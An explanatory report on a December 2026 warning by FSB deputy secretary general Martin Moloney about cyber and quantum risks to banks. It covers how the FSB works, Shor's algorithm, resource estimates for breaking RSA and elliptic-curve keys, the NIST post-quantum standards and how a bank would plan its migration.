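# The Financial Stability Board official's warning on cyber and quantum risks, December 2026

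## What the official said on 3 December 2026, and the background needed to follow it

On 3 December 2026 Martin Moloney, deputy secretary general of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), told a banking conference in London that regulators had no clear way to get the tools they would need to protect banks against advances in hacking and decryption. The G20, a group of the world's largest economies, set up the FSB after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks to the world financial system and coordinate the national authorities that deal with them. The FSB usually focuses on debt, bank failures and market panics, but Moloney's warning was about attackers who break into banks' computers and the possibility that someone will break the encryption that protects nearly every electronic payment.

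### The remarks and their source

Moloney spoke at the Financial Times's banking summit. The public knows of his remarks through the news agency Reuters, whose report ran the same day as The Jerusalem Post's *Global finance watchdogs struggle to mitigate growing cyber risks, official warn*. No transcript or recording appears to be public. A shorter item, PYMNTS's *FSB Official Says Regulators Struggle to Keep Up* (2026), has a slightly softer version, in which the threats "may have outpaced" the regulators' abilities.

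Reuters quoted Moloney directly only once, saying it was "not obvious or clear how we get to where we need to". According to Reuters, he was referring to the development of regulatory and supervisory toolkits that would keep banks safe while hacking and decryption advance quickly. The better-known phrase from the report, that regulators are "struggling to keep pace", is Reuters' paraphrase, and he may or may not have put it that way himself. That phrase is a judgment of how regulators are doing, while his quoted words are about how unclear the way forward is and leave open how well protected banks are today. Reuters itself described his comments as some of the bluntest yet from a financial watchdog.

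Reuters attributed five points to him:

1. Regulators do not have a clear way to develop rules and supervisory methods that match the speed of the threats.
2. Risks such as quantum-powered decryption are hard for a global body to handle, because its member governments treat them as matters of national security and may disagree about what to do.
3. Standard-setting bodies, the FSB among them, will have to coordinate more closely to get messages about cyber resilience to financial firms.
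4. Making banks hold more capital is not necessarily the right way to make them resilient to cyberattacks. (Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, so that losses fall on them first.)
5. National cybersecurity centres, the government agencies that advise on defending computer systems, will play an important part.

Some of these points are more modest than the headline. The third, as Reuters reported it, is about getting messages to firms, which is much less than agreeing common rules. The fourth includes the words "not necessarily", so it doesn't rule out capital helping somewhat. Reuters mentioned no new measure or deadline from the FSB.

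According to the conference biography in XLoD Global's *Martin Moloney*, he was previously secretary general of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators. Before that he ran the financial regulator in Jersey and held senior posts at the Central Bank of Ireland. He had therefore run a standard-setter himself before complaining about coordination between them. He is not a cryptographer, and nothing in the reported remarks is a technical forecast. A year earlier to the day, Mondo Visione (2025) had listed him for a panel on cross-border payments at the same newspaper's banking summit.

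He was also not necessarily speaking for the whole organisation. FSB's *Mind the speed* (2025), the published text of a speech on technology and finance that its secretary general gave in March 2025, opened with a notice that the views were the speaker's and did not necessarily reflect those of the FSB or its members. It seems sensible to read Moloney's remarks likewise as the opinion of a senior member of staff who sees the problem up close.

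On the Tuesday of that week, as The Jerusalem Post also reported, Britain's financial watchdog told banks to make contingency plans to protect their encryption against advances in AI. On the Wednesday, a coalition of US technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption, after the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, warned about AI-powered breakthroughs. On the Thursday, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, told institutions to plan ahead for changing their own encryption, and pointed to a survey in which it had found action plans missing. The British prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the threat was significant but neither immediate nor widespread.

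### What the FSB is, and why it cannot give a bank an order

According to its own history (FSB, 2018), the FSB began as the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that first met in Washington in April 1999. In November 2008, at the height of the financial crisis, the G20 leaders called for the Forum to admit more countries, and in April 2009 they relaunched it as the FSB with a broader mandate. They endorsed its charter at their Pittsburgh summit that September. The FSB's objective, as summarised in The Global Treasurer's *G20 Endorses FSB's Charter to Promote Financial Stability* (2009), is to coordinate the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, and to promote effective regulation.

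The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 economies and a few other financial centres, along with the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the main standard-setting bodies. The secretariat in Basel, Switzerland, has a staff of about 40. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, is the chair.

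The Plenary, the meeting of all members, makes the FSB's decisions. Under the FSB's original charter, it meets at least twice a year, and a country's number of seats reflects the size of its economy and financial markets, but extra seats do not let any country outvote the rest. A 2012 FSB report to the G20 recommended that policy decisions continue to rest on consensus. The *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013), from New Rules for Global Finance, a coalition that favoured a larger membership, describes the Plenary as the sole decision-making body and says it works by consensus. This bears directly on Moloney's second point, because a body that needs everyone's agreement will have trouble with any subject on which governments see their security interests differently.

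The FSB mostly produces documents: assessments of where the financial system is vulnerable, recommendations, progress reports to the G20, and peer reviews, in which members examine how one country has carried out its commitments. Some of these already concern computer security. The schedule that Mondo Visione printed for November 2025 included peer reviews of Spain and the Netherlands that focused on their financial sectors' cyber resilience. The FSB (2026) also named AI and operational resilience among its priorities for 2026. Operational resilience is a bank's ability to keep its important services running, or to restore them in time, when something fails. Quantum computing and encryption are not among the headline priorities, although work on them could fall under either AI or operational resilience.

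None of this legally binds banks. The FSB cannot make law, fine anyone or send inspectors into a bank. Its members make commitments when they join, including one to implement international financial standards, but the members themselves must carry them out. Two other kinds of body work more closely with banks, and news reports often confuse them with the FSB.

Standard-setting bodies are international committees that each agree rules for one part of finance. The one for banks is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors founded in 1974 and which brings together bank supervisors from its member countries. It is best known for its capital requirements, which set the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its owners. Like the FSB, it has no legal authority of its own, so its standards take effect when member countries write them into national rules.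 Reuters called the FSB a global standard setter, which is roughly right. Under its charter, the FSB helps align the standard-setting bodies' work and deal with overlaps and gaps between them, and it can develop standards in areas outside their remits.

Supervisors are the authorities that check individual banks and can order them to change. They include FINMA and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England. A bank has to produce a list of its encryption methods by a certain date only if a supervisor or national law requires it.

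The FSB therefore influences banks through the powers of other bodies, and that influence can still be considerable. Every November it publishes a list of global systemically important banks, those whose failure would do the most damage across borders. The Basel Committee's standards call for extra capital at the banks on the list, and national authorities impose it. The FSB's 2026 guidance on how financial firms should adopt AI could have a softer influence. The law firm Linklaters observed in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* (2026) that the practices were not mandatory but that supervisors might come to use them to judge whether firms meet existing obligations. An FSB recommendation on encryption could presumably take effect through either binding requirements or supervisors' judgments. Both routes take time and depend on members agreeing first on what to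 recommend.

### Encryption, keys and signatures

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In the oldest and simplest method, the sender and receiver share one key, which both scrambles and unscrambles the message. This is fast, and banks use it for most of their data. But the two sides must agree on the key beforehand, which is awkward for a bank with millions of customers on the open internet.

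Public-key cryptography, which researchers developed in the 1970s, avoids this problem. Each party has two linked keys, one published and one kept secret. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it.

The best-known method is RSA, named after the initials of its inventors. A toy version starts with two prime numbers, 3 and 11, which multiply to 33. The public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To encrypt the message 4, the sender raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. To decrypt it, the recipient raises 31 to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 4, the original message.

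The secret 7 depends on the two primes, because 7 multiplied by 3 must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). So anyone who can split 33 back into 3 and 11 can work out the secret key from the public one. That takes a moment with 33, but a common size of real RSA key uses a product of 617 digits, and no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer split a number like that in any useful length of time. RSA's protection depends entirely on that difficulty. Other widely used public-key methods, built on elliptic curves, depend on a different mathematical problem, but their public keys also determine the secret ones, and only the difficulty of the calculation protects them.

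The same pair of keys can produce a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. The owner uses the secret key first. To sign the message 4, the owner raises it to the power 7, keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16, and sends 4 and 16 together. Anyone can then raise 16 to the power 3, divide by 33, get the remainder 4, and conclude that the signature came from the holder of the secret key. Real systems add safeguards, and sign a short digest of the message instead of the message itself. A signature doesn't keep the message secret, but it gives the receiver a reason to believe that an instruction is genuine, which matters to a bank at least as much as secrecy.

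### One bank transfer, step by step

Suppose that a tenant pays the rent from a banking app. The details differ between banks and countries, but the general pattern is common.

The phone must first check that it has reached the real bank. The bank's server sends a certificate, a small file containing the bank's name and public key, digitally signed by a company that vouches for such files. The phone already holds that company's public key and uses it to check the signature. The server then signs part of the conversation with the bank's secret key, to show that it is the bank and has not merely copied the certificate.

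Next the phone and the bank need a shared key. Each creates a new pair of keys for this session, sends the public half to the other, and combines its own secret half with the public half it receives. Both get the same number. An eavesdropper who recorded the whole exchange would have both public halves but could not compute that number from them. The phone and the bank then use it for fast, shared-key encryption of the account details and the amount.

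The tenant approves the payment with a fingerprint. In many apps, this prompts the phone to sign the approval with a secret key in a protected chip, which gives the bank evidence that the approval for this payment came from this phone. The bank deducts the money and sends an instruction through the payment system to the landlord's bank. The instruction typically travels over an encrypted link and carries a signature or similar code, which the receiving side checks before acting. Card payments use some of the same methods. The chip in a modern card can produce a signature that the shop's terminal uses to check that the card is genuine. The chip also produces a code, based on a key it shares with the issuing bank, that the bank uses to check the transaction.

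An attacker who could compute secret keys from public ones could recover the session's shared key from a recording and read what passed between the tenant and the bank. The attacker could also forge signatures, and so pose as the bank to the customer or, if other controls failed, send a payment instruction that looked genuine to the receiving bank. Forgery is the threat that could move money, and on a large enough scale it would leave banks unsure which instructions to trust.

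### Quantum computers and post-quantum cryptography

A quantum computer computes with the quantum states of very small or very cold objects, such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. Its basic unit, the qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a well-designed program makes the combinations that lead to wrong answers cancel out. This brings little or no advantage for most tasks but an enormous one for a few mathematical problems, including those that protect RSA and elliptic-curve keys. Specialists call a machine large and reliable enough to break these keys in practice a cryptographically relevant quantum computer. No one has publicly shown one yet, but governments and banks are already preparing because changing a whole industry's encryption takes years.

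The replacement they have in mind is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), a set of encryption and signature methods that run on the phones and servers people already have. Despite its name, PQC needs no quantum equipment. It relies on different mathematical problems, which researchers believe are hard for both quantum and ordinary computers to solve. In the rent example, the bank's certificate, the exchange of session keys and the signature on the payment instruction would each switch to a new method, and the tenant would notice nothing. The difficulty is finding and changing every place where the older methods are used, including in equipment and software that belong to a bank's suppliers.

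### Attacks on software and attacks on mathematics

Reuters paraphrased Moloney as referring to "hacking and decryption", which are different dangers. Hacking mostly exploits mistakes in software. An attacker who finds a flaw in the bank's server does not need to break any encryption, because the server has to unscramble the tenant's instruction to carry it out, and the attacker can read or change it there. The usual remedy is a patch, a correction from the software's maker, which the bank has to install before someone uses the flaw. Decryption attacks the mathematics behind the encryption. It can work against a bank whose software has no flaws, and patching one program will not fix the problem, because every system that uses the same method becomes weak at the same moment.

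Until recently, cyberattacks and quantum computing were separate problems, the first already present and the second still to come. AI has complicated this. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported security agencies' assessment that AI could make it faster and cheaper to find and exploit software flaws. The FSB (2026) had announced in August that its chair had written to G20 ministers about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models of the time, and particularly about its effect on cyber risk. The NSA's warning concerned mathematical advances by AI companies that threaten encryption and did not require a quantum computer. Officials therefore spent the first days of December recommending quantum-safe encryption in response to news about AI, and the "quantum" in headlines about Moloney's speech describes only part of what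 regulators were facing that week.

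## How a quantum computer would break bank encryption, and the standards written against it

In November 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at AT&T, presented a method that would let a quantum computer split a large number into its prime factors. Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* applies the method to both problems that protect most public keys today: factoring, which RSA relies on, and the discrete logarithm, which elliptic-curve keys rely on. Nobody had a machine that could run it, but cryptographers were alarmed by how slowly the work grows. Doubling the length of the number multiplies the steps by only about eight. An ordinary computer using the best known method would need about 2¹¹² operations, a 34-digit number, to break a common RSA key, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial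 applications* (2026). That key, the 617-digit product mentioned earlier, is called RSA-2048 because it is 2,048 bits long.

### Shor's algorithm, worked for the number 21

Suppose an attacker wants to factor 21. The attacker picks a base, say 2, and multiplies by it repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 21. The results are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, then 2 again. The sequence repeats every six steps, so its period is 6.

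The attacker can use the period to calculate the factors. Since 2 to the power 6, or 64, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21, 64 − 1 = 63 is a multiple of 21. Because 6 is even, the attacker can halve it and use 2 cubed, which is 8, to split 63 into (8 − 1) × (8 + 1), or 7 × 9. 21 divides 7 × 9 but does not divide 7 or 9 alone, so each must share a factor with 21. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3. A computer can find such common divisors quickly even for numbers of 617 digits.

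Some bases fail. Base 4 has a period of 3, which is odd, so the attacker can't halve it. Base 5 has a period of 6, but 5 cubed is 125, one less than a multiple of 21, so the common divisors are 1 and 21. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a random base works at least half the time for an RSA number, so a few attempts are enough.

Finding the period is the only step that needs a quantum computer. For a real RSA key, the sequence is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow until it repeats. A quantum computer can put a row of qubits into a combination of all the exponents in a huge range and compute the remainder for each in a single pass. Reading the qubits at this point would return one exponent at random, so the machine first applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes readings that do not fit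 the period mostly cancel out.

For 21, nine qubits are enough to count from 0 to 511, and the likely readings lie near multiples of 512 ÷ 6: 0, 85, 171, 256, 341 and 427. If the machine returns 427, an ordinary computer works out that 427/512 is very close to 5/6, whose denominator, 6, is the period. If it returns 171, the nearest simple fraction is 1/3. The attacker tests 3 as the period, finds that 2 cubed leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 21, not 1, and runs the machine again.

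The same idea breaks elliptic-curve keys, which are built from a public starting point on a curve and a rule for adding points. The secret key is a number, k, and the public key is the sum of k copies of the starting point. The attacker has the quantum computer add m copies of the starting point to n copies of the public key, for all values of m and n at once. Because each copy of the public key equals k copies of the starting point, raising m by k and lowering n by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The sums again form a repeating pattern, in two directions instead of one, and its spacing is the secret key.

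Shared-key ciphers such as AES, which protect most of a bank's data, have no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on them is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one key among N candidates in roughly the square root of N steps. A 128-bit AES key would take about 2⁶⁴ steps, and one machine doing a million steps a second would need more than half a million years. A 256-bit key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. Banks can therefore keep AES, with longer keys where they want a wider margin, but they will have to replace RSA and elliptic curves.

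### How large a machine it would take

Even on good hardware, about one qubit operation in a thousand goes wrong, and Shor's algorithm needs millions or billions of operations. Error correction deals with this by spreading each dependable "logical" qubit over tens, hundreds or thousands of physical ones and constantly checking them for errors. To estimate what an attack would require, researchers count the logical qubits, the physical qubits and the Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate is a three-qubit operation that is resource-intensive on an error-corrected machine, and the number of these gates largely determines how long the attack takes.

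In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) cut the number of qubits to under a million, with a running time of under a week, without assuming better hardware. Both estimates are based on a square grid of qubits, each linked only to its neighbours, with an error rate of one in a thousand operations and a round of error checking every microsecond. Much of the saving came from approximate arithmetic, which reduced the logical qubits needed from about 6,200 to about 1,400. Gidney also packed idle logical qubits more tightly, using 430 physical qubits for each instead of 1,352. These changes make the attack slower, because a single run takes about 12 hours and the attacker needs nine runs on average.

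In 2026 other groups published lower estimates by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) kept Gidney's error rate and speed but used error-correcting codes that pack many logical qubits into one block, which requires links between qubits that are not neighbours. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used similar codes on a machine that holds single atoms in beams of light and moves them. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, estimated the resources needed with "cat qubits", circuits designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never occurs. For elliptic curves, the best-known figure is Google's, from *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues,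 2026).

| Key | Estimate | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting grid | under 1 million | under a week |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Longer links between qubits | under 100,000 | about a month |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
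| RSA-2048 | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Superconducting grid | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Movable atoms | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| 256-bit elliptic curve | Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | Cat qubits | about 29,600 | about 1 hour |

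Among the RSA estimates, only those from 2019 and 2025 are directly comparable, as *4,099 Qubits*, an article on a specialist website, points out. The later designs need fewer qubits, but each qubit must meet stricter requirements. The Pinnacle design needs ten links per qubit in a layout that is not flat, and Babbush and colleagues think that a larger machine with four links per qubit is better understood and probably easier to build. The cat-qubit figure depends on each qubit going about a hundred years without one particular type of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If the true time is about an hour, the design needs about 45,000 qubits. The widely reported figure of 10,000 atoms is correct, but a machine of that size would take almost three years to break one elliptic-curve key and about a hundred years to break RSA-2048, according to QuTech's *expert commentary what do new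 quantum resource estimates mean for encryption* (2026).

Elliptic-curve keys are the easier target because they are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength. The attack designed by Babbush and colleagues at Google needs either 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates, or 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates. Gidney's attack on RSA needs 6.5 billion gates in total. Half of the elliptic-curve calculation doesn't depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do that half beforehand and finish the rest in about 9 to 12 minutes. The Google team studied the curve that Bitcoin uses but says the same applies to similar curves, which should include those that banks use.

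The Google team did not publish its circuits, for fear of helping attackers. It instead released a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others confirm that the core circuit exists without seeing it. The secrecy does not seem to have slowed the field for long. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites circuits from the same year that use 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates. In October, Ivezic's *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (2026) described a design that performs the core step on 893 logical qubits. AI is also helping to lower the estimates. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) describes a search, driven by language models, that found RSA-2048 circuits with less than a sixth as many gates as Gidney's.

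### What existing machines can do

Today's machines are far smaller. *Blueprint for DOE Quantum Supercomputing* (Bennink, Blume-Kohout and colleagues, 2026), a plan from the US national laboratories, puts the state of the art at about 5,000 operations on about 100 physical qubits. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, but as of March 2026 they had not used it for computation.

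News of "logical qubits" can make the gap look smaller than it is. In November 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago reported a calculation on 70 of them, compared with the 1,200 needed for an attack. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, described the calculation as beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. But the error correction made errors only about ten times rarer, and the calculation used 468 T gates, the basic operation from which such machines build Toffoli gates. The attack on an elliptic curve needs 70 million Toffoli gates, each built from several T gates, so the experiment was more than 100,000 times too short. Within days, Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported that Quantinuum's Helios machine had reached a record failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, which is still too high for a calculation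 of tens of millions of steps.

Bennink and colleagues expect the best machines to have 25 to 100 logical qubits in 2028, 60 to 200 in 2029, and 1,000 to 2,000 in 2031 to 2033. By that last period, the machines should also be able to run at least a billion of the resource-intensive operations. The researchers call these figures moderately optimistic best guesses, and they had chemistry and physics in mind, not codebreaking. But a machine in the upper half of the 2031 to 2033 range would be large enough to run either attack.

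### Stolen recordings and forged signatures

An attacker can copy encrypted data today and store it until someone can break the encryption, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A recording of the rent payment described earlier, for instance, contains everything a quantum computer would need to recover the session's shared key. Copying leaves the original data untouched, so outsiders can't tell how much of this is happening.

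The attack is limited in practice because the phone and the bank make new keys for each session. The attacker would have to run Shor's algorithm again for every recording, taking minutes or days each time. The owner of an early machine would presumably ignore a rent payment and choose merger talks or the accounts of people under sanctions. Systems that still use one long-lived RSA key to protect every session are more exposed, because breaking that key lets the attacker decrypt all the recordings.

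Forged signatures pose a different danger from stolen data, because nobody can forge one until the quantum computer exists. A bank that changes its signature method in time avoids the problem, whereas no later change of encryption can protect data that an attacker has already copied. But a bank that is late with signatures risks far more than the loss of secrets. Babbush and colleagues list uses of elliptic-curve signatures that include software updates, the checks that a computer makes when it starts up, and administrators' access to cloud systems. The keys behind these often stay the same for years, so even a slow quantum computer could break one while it is still in use. An attacker could spend months breaking the key of a company that supplies cash machines, and then sign a malicious update that every machine trusting that key would install.

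Banks and other traditional financial institutions generally have several safeguards around a payment, as Babbush and colleagues note, but on most blockchains one forged signature can move money that the owner will never recover.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation has started early enough. Let X be the number of years for which its data must stay secret, Y the years it needs to change its encryption, and Z the years until a cryptographically relevant quantum computer exists. The organisation has a problem if

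X + Y > Z.

Suppose a bank's loan files must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 7 years, and the machine arrives in 12. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 17 years, which is 5 more than 12. A file sent under the old encryption just before the migration ends in year 7 must stay secret until year 17, but an attacker who recorded it can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 5 years. A file sent today is safe because its 10 years run out before the machine arrives. Files sent under the old encryption after year 2 are exposed, and the later they are sent, the longer the exposure, so the bank would have to finish migrating within two years to avoid it altogether.

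The bank has more leeway with payment signatures. A payment that settles the same day does not need years of protection afterwards, so X is close to zero, and a 7-year migration fits within the 12 years with 5 to spare. This holds only if the bank replaces every old signature key by then, including those built into equipment.

### The NIST standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an open competition in 2016 to find replacements. Cryptographers submitted methods and tried to break each other's. NIST published the first three standards in August 2024.

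ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a shared key. In the rent example, the phone would send the bank a fresh public key, the bank would use it to encrypt a random secret, and only the phone could decrypt the reply. ML-DSA produces digital signatures and is the general replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. SLH-DSA also produces signatures, but its security depends on hash functions, which are well-studied routines that reduce a message to a short digest.

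NIST has picked two more methods to turn into standards. In 2022 it chose Falcon, a signature method with the standard name FN-DSA. In March 2025 it added HQC, a method for agreeing on keys that uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. ML-KEM, ML-DSA and FN-DSA are all based on lattices.

A lattice is a regular grid of points that continues forever in every direction. On a sheet of paper, it is easy to see which grid point is closest to a given spot. In hundreds of dimensions, nobody knows a fast way to find the closest point, even with a quantum computer, unless they have a specially convenient description of the grid.

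ML-KEM uses this problem in the form of equations with small errors. Suppose the secret is the numbers 3 and 5, and all sums keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. Twice the first number plus seven times the second is 41, which leaves 7, but the owner adds a small error and publishes 8. Eleven times the first plus four times the second is 53, which leaves 2, and the owner publishes 1. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret from two such equations with school algebra. With them, each step of the algebra multiplies and combines the errors, and in a large system they soon become too large to recover the answer this way. The exact results form a grid, and the published numbers are a point close to it. The middle-sized version of ML-KEM has a secret of 768 numbers and uses remainders after dividing by 3,329.

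Nobody has proved that lattice problems or factoring are hard. Confidence in both comes from years of failed attacks, and such evidence can mislead. In 2022 researchers used ordinary computers to break Rainbow and SIKE, two methods that had reached the late rounds of NIST's competition. Neither used lattices, but the episode helps explain why NIST wants standards that rest on several different problems. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that the new methods need as much study of possible quantum attacks as RSA has had. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a result about lattices. During the changeover many systems use a hybrid of an old method and a new one, so that an attacker has to break both.

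Size is the main cost of the new methods. The table gives sizes in bytes, with the elliptic-curve methods in use today for comparison.

| Method | Purpose | Public key | Signature or key-agreement reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curve (X25519) | Agreeing on a key | 32 | 32 |
| ML-KEM-768 | Agreeing on a key | 1,184 | 1,088 |
| Elliptic curve (P-256) | Signature | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Signature | 1,312 | 2,420 |
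| SLH-DSA-128s | Signature | 32 | 7,856 |
| FN-DSA-512 | Signature | 897 | 666 |

A phone or a web server can easily handle a few thousand extra bytes, but longer signatures cause problems for equipment and message formats designed for short ones. A payment message with room for a 64-byte signature can't carry one of 2,420 bytes, and a chip card has little memory and a slow connection to the terminal. In such cases, a bank has to redesign the system to fit the longer signature, usually together with its suppliers and the other banks on the network.

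### Is such a machine far off?

More than thirty years after Shor's paper, no one has publicly used a quantum computer to break a key of the size that banks use. Experimenters factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, both times using what they already knew about the answer to simplify the circuit. The resource estimates also describe ideal machines. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, notes that Gidney's million-qubit estimate assumes a grid with no defective qubits, which no manufacturer could guarantee.

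Forecasts of when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer will arrive are uncertain. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) combines surveys of experts, which centre on 2038 to 2040, with a projection from hardware trends, which centres near 2052. Together they give about a one-in-six chance of such a machine by 2035, nearly 30% by 2040 and about 60% by 2050. Opinion has been moving towards earlier dates. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) finds that experts' probabilities have doubled since 2022, and if the projection from the US laboratories holds, a large enough machine would exist by the early 2030s.

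The result of Mosca's sum depends on when the machine arrives. If it arrives in 2052, the bank in the example has 26 years and needs only 17, so it could migrate without rushing or losing anything. If it arrives in 2035, the bank has 9 years, its last files are exposed for 8, and its signature keys are safe with only 2 years to spare. A one-in-six chance of that seems too high for a payment system to accept, particularly because a bank that starts too late can't take back what attackers have copied, which is worse than losing some money and convenience by starting too early.

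Migration takes banks years whether a large enough quantum computer is ten years away or thirty, because they have to track down the old methods, test the new ones with other banks, and replace equipment that can't run them. Gidney does not expect such a machine by 2030, but he supports the draft NIST timetable, which would discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and forbid them after 2035. He explains, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow."

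## Financial authorities begin planning the change of encryption, 2025 to summer 2026

Between March 2025 and July 2026, cybersecurity agencies, central banks and regulators published dated plans for moving to post-quantum cryptography, most of which allow until 2035. *Quantum-readiness for the financial system*, a roadmap by Auer, Dodson and colleagues (2025), warns against treating the move as a simple swap of one method for another. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves as a bank for central banks and hosts the FSB's secretariat in Basel, published the roadmap, although the views in it are the authors' own. The roadmap describes a change that reaches from chips and network equipment up to contracts and company policies, and that no bank can finish alone.

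### One bank's migration, step by step

Suppose a mid-sized bank has a mobile app, cash machines and its own cards, and buys most of its software from outside. It starts with a cryptographic inventory, a list of where it uses cryptography, which methods it uses and who supplies them. Scanning tools can find much of this automatically, but staff have to check older systems and sealed security equipment by hand. One entry might record that the connection between the app and the bank's server uses an elliptic-curve method to agree on keys, runs on a particular supplier's software, and carries account data that must stay secret for ten years. Ivezic's *FINMA Quantum Guidance Puts a Mid-2027 Date on Swiss PQC Roadmaps* (2026) estimates that a financial institution needs six months to a year to make an inventory good enough to base decisions on. Ivezic runs a firm that advises companies on quantum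 technology, so he has an interest in banks taking the matter seriously.

The inventory usually reveals extra work, because many systems still use version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that sets up encrypted connections like the one in the rent example. The new methods do not work with TLS 1.2, so the bank has to move those systems to TLS 1.3 before it can change their encryption.

Next the bank ranks the entries by risk, using the kind of calculation in Mosca's inequality. Data that must stay secret for decades ranks high because attackers may already be copying it. Some signatures also rank high. The bank may need to prove in 25 years that a customer digitally signed a mortgage today, and by then a forger might be able to produce an equally convincing signature. Auer and colleagues suggest that banks may have to add a quantum-safe signature to such contracts. They also point out that long-lived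 devices may need to be able to check post-quantum signatures when they leave the factory, so that they can recognise genuine software updates later.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) suggests that banks can pilot the change on less critical systems before the riskiest ones, so that early mistakes do little harm. The group advises the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large advanced economies.

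The bank can complete its inventory and ranking largely on its own schedule. After that, it depends on other organisations.

A bank sorts its systems into those it must change itself, those a supplier must change, and those that will update automatically, as many cloud services do. It needs to know when suppliers will deliver their changes, but the G7 group notes that detailed plans can be hard to get from them. A mid-sized bank has little bargaining power over a company that sells the same core banking software to a hundred others. It can write the requirement into new contracts and renewals, but if the supplier plans to deliver in 2030, the bank will have to wait or change supplier, which could take just as long.

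Banks keep their most important secret keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant machines that sign and decrypt internally so that the keys never leave them. Updating the surrounding software isn't enough if the module can't run the new signature method. Banks can update some modules but must replace others. The new keys also need new certificates, so the company that vouches for the bank's identity must change its methods too, and customers' phones must recognise that company's new key.

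**Cards and terminals.** The longer signatures are difficult for a card's chip to handle. Auer and colleagues single out shop terminals as another difficult case, because they have little computing power and must respond quickly. Banks can replace cards as they expire, but shops and payment companies own the terminals, and the card networks set the format for both. New cards will also have to work in old terminals for years. The code that the issuing bank checks before approving a payment is easier to deal with, because it generally relies on a shared key, which Shor's algorithm does not break.

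A new signature on a payment instruction is useless if the receiving bank or payment system can't check it. Everyone on a network therefore has to agree on the method, the key size and whether to keep an old method alongside it, and then test that their systems work together. Cross-border payment systems need the same agreement between countries.

A bank can run old and new encryption methods together in two ways. In a hybrid, an attacker has to break both methods, so the bank is still protected if someone finds a flaw in the new one. The bank can instead accept either method, which lets it deal with partners that are not ready for the new one, but a connection that uses the old method has no quantum protection. An attacker may also try to trick two systems that support the new method into using the old one.

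Government agencies disagree about hybrids. Auer and colleagues report that the German and French cybersecurity agencies want organisations, where possible, to use post-quantum methods only in hybrid form. The NSA is confident enough in the new methods not to require hybrids in US national security systems, and it sees a risk that the added complexity will cause mistakes and prolong the change. An international bank may need to satisfy agencies on both sides.

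The bank gets the full benefit of the change only when it stops accepting the old encryption method, which is the step it controls least. Every organisation that uses a shared protocol has to agree on a cut-off date, unless someone builds a way for those that are late to stay connected. The bank cuts off some of its partners if it switches off the old method early, and if one large partner is late, the others may have to keep that weak method running.

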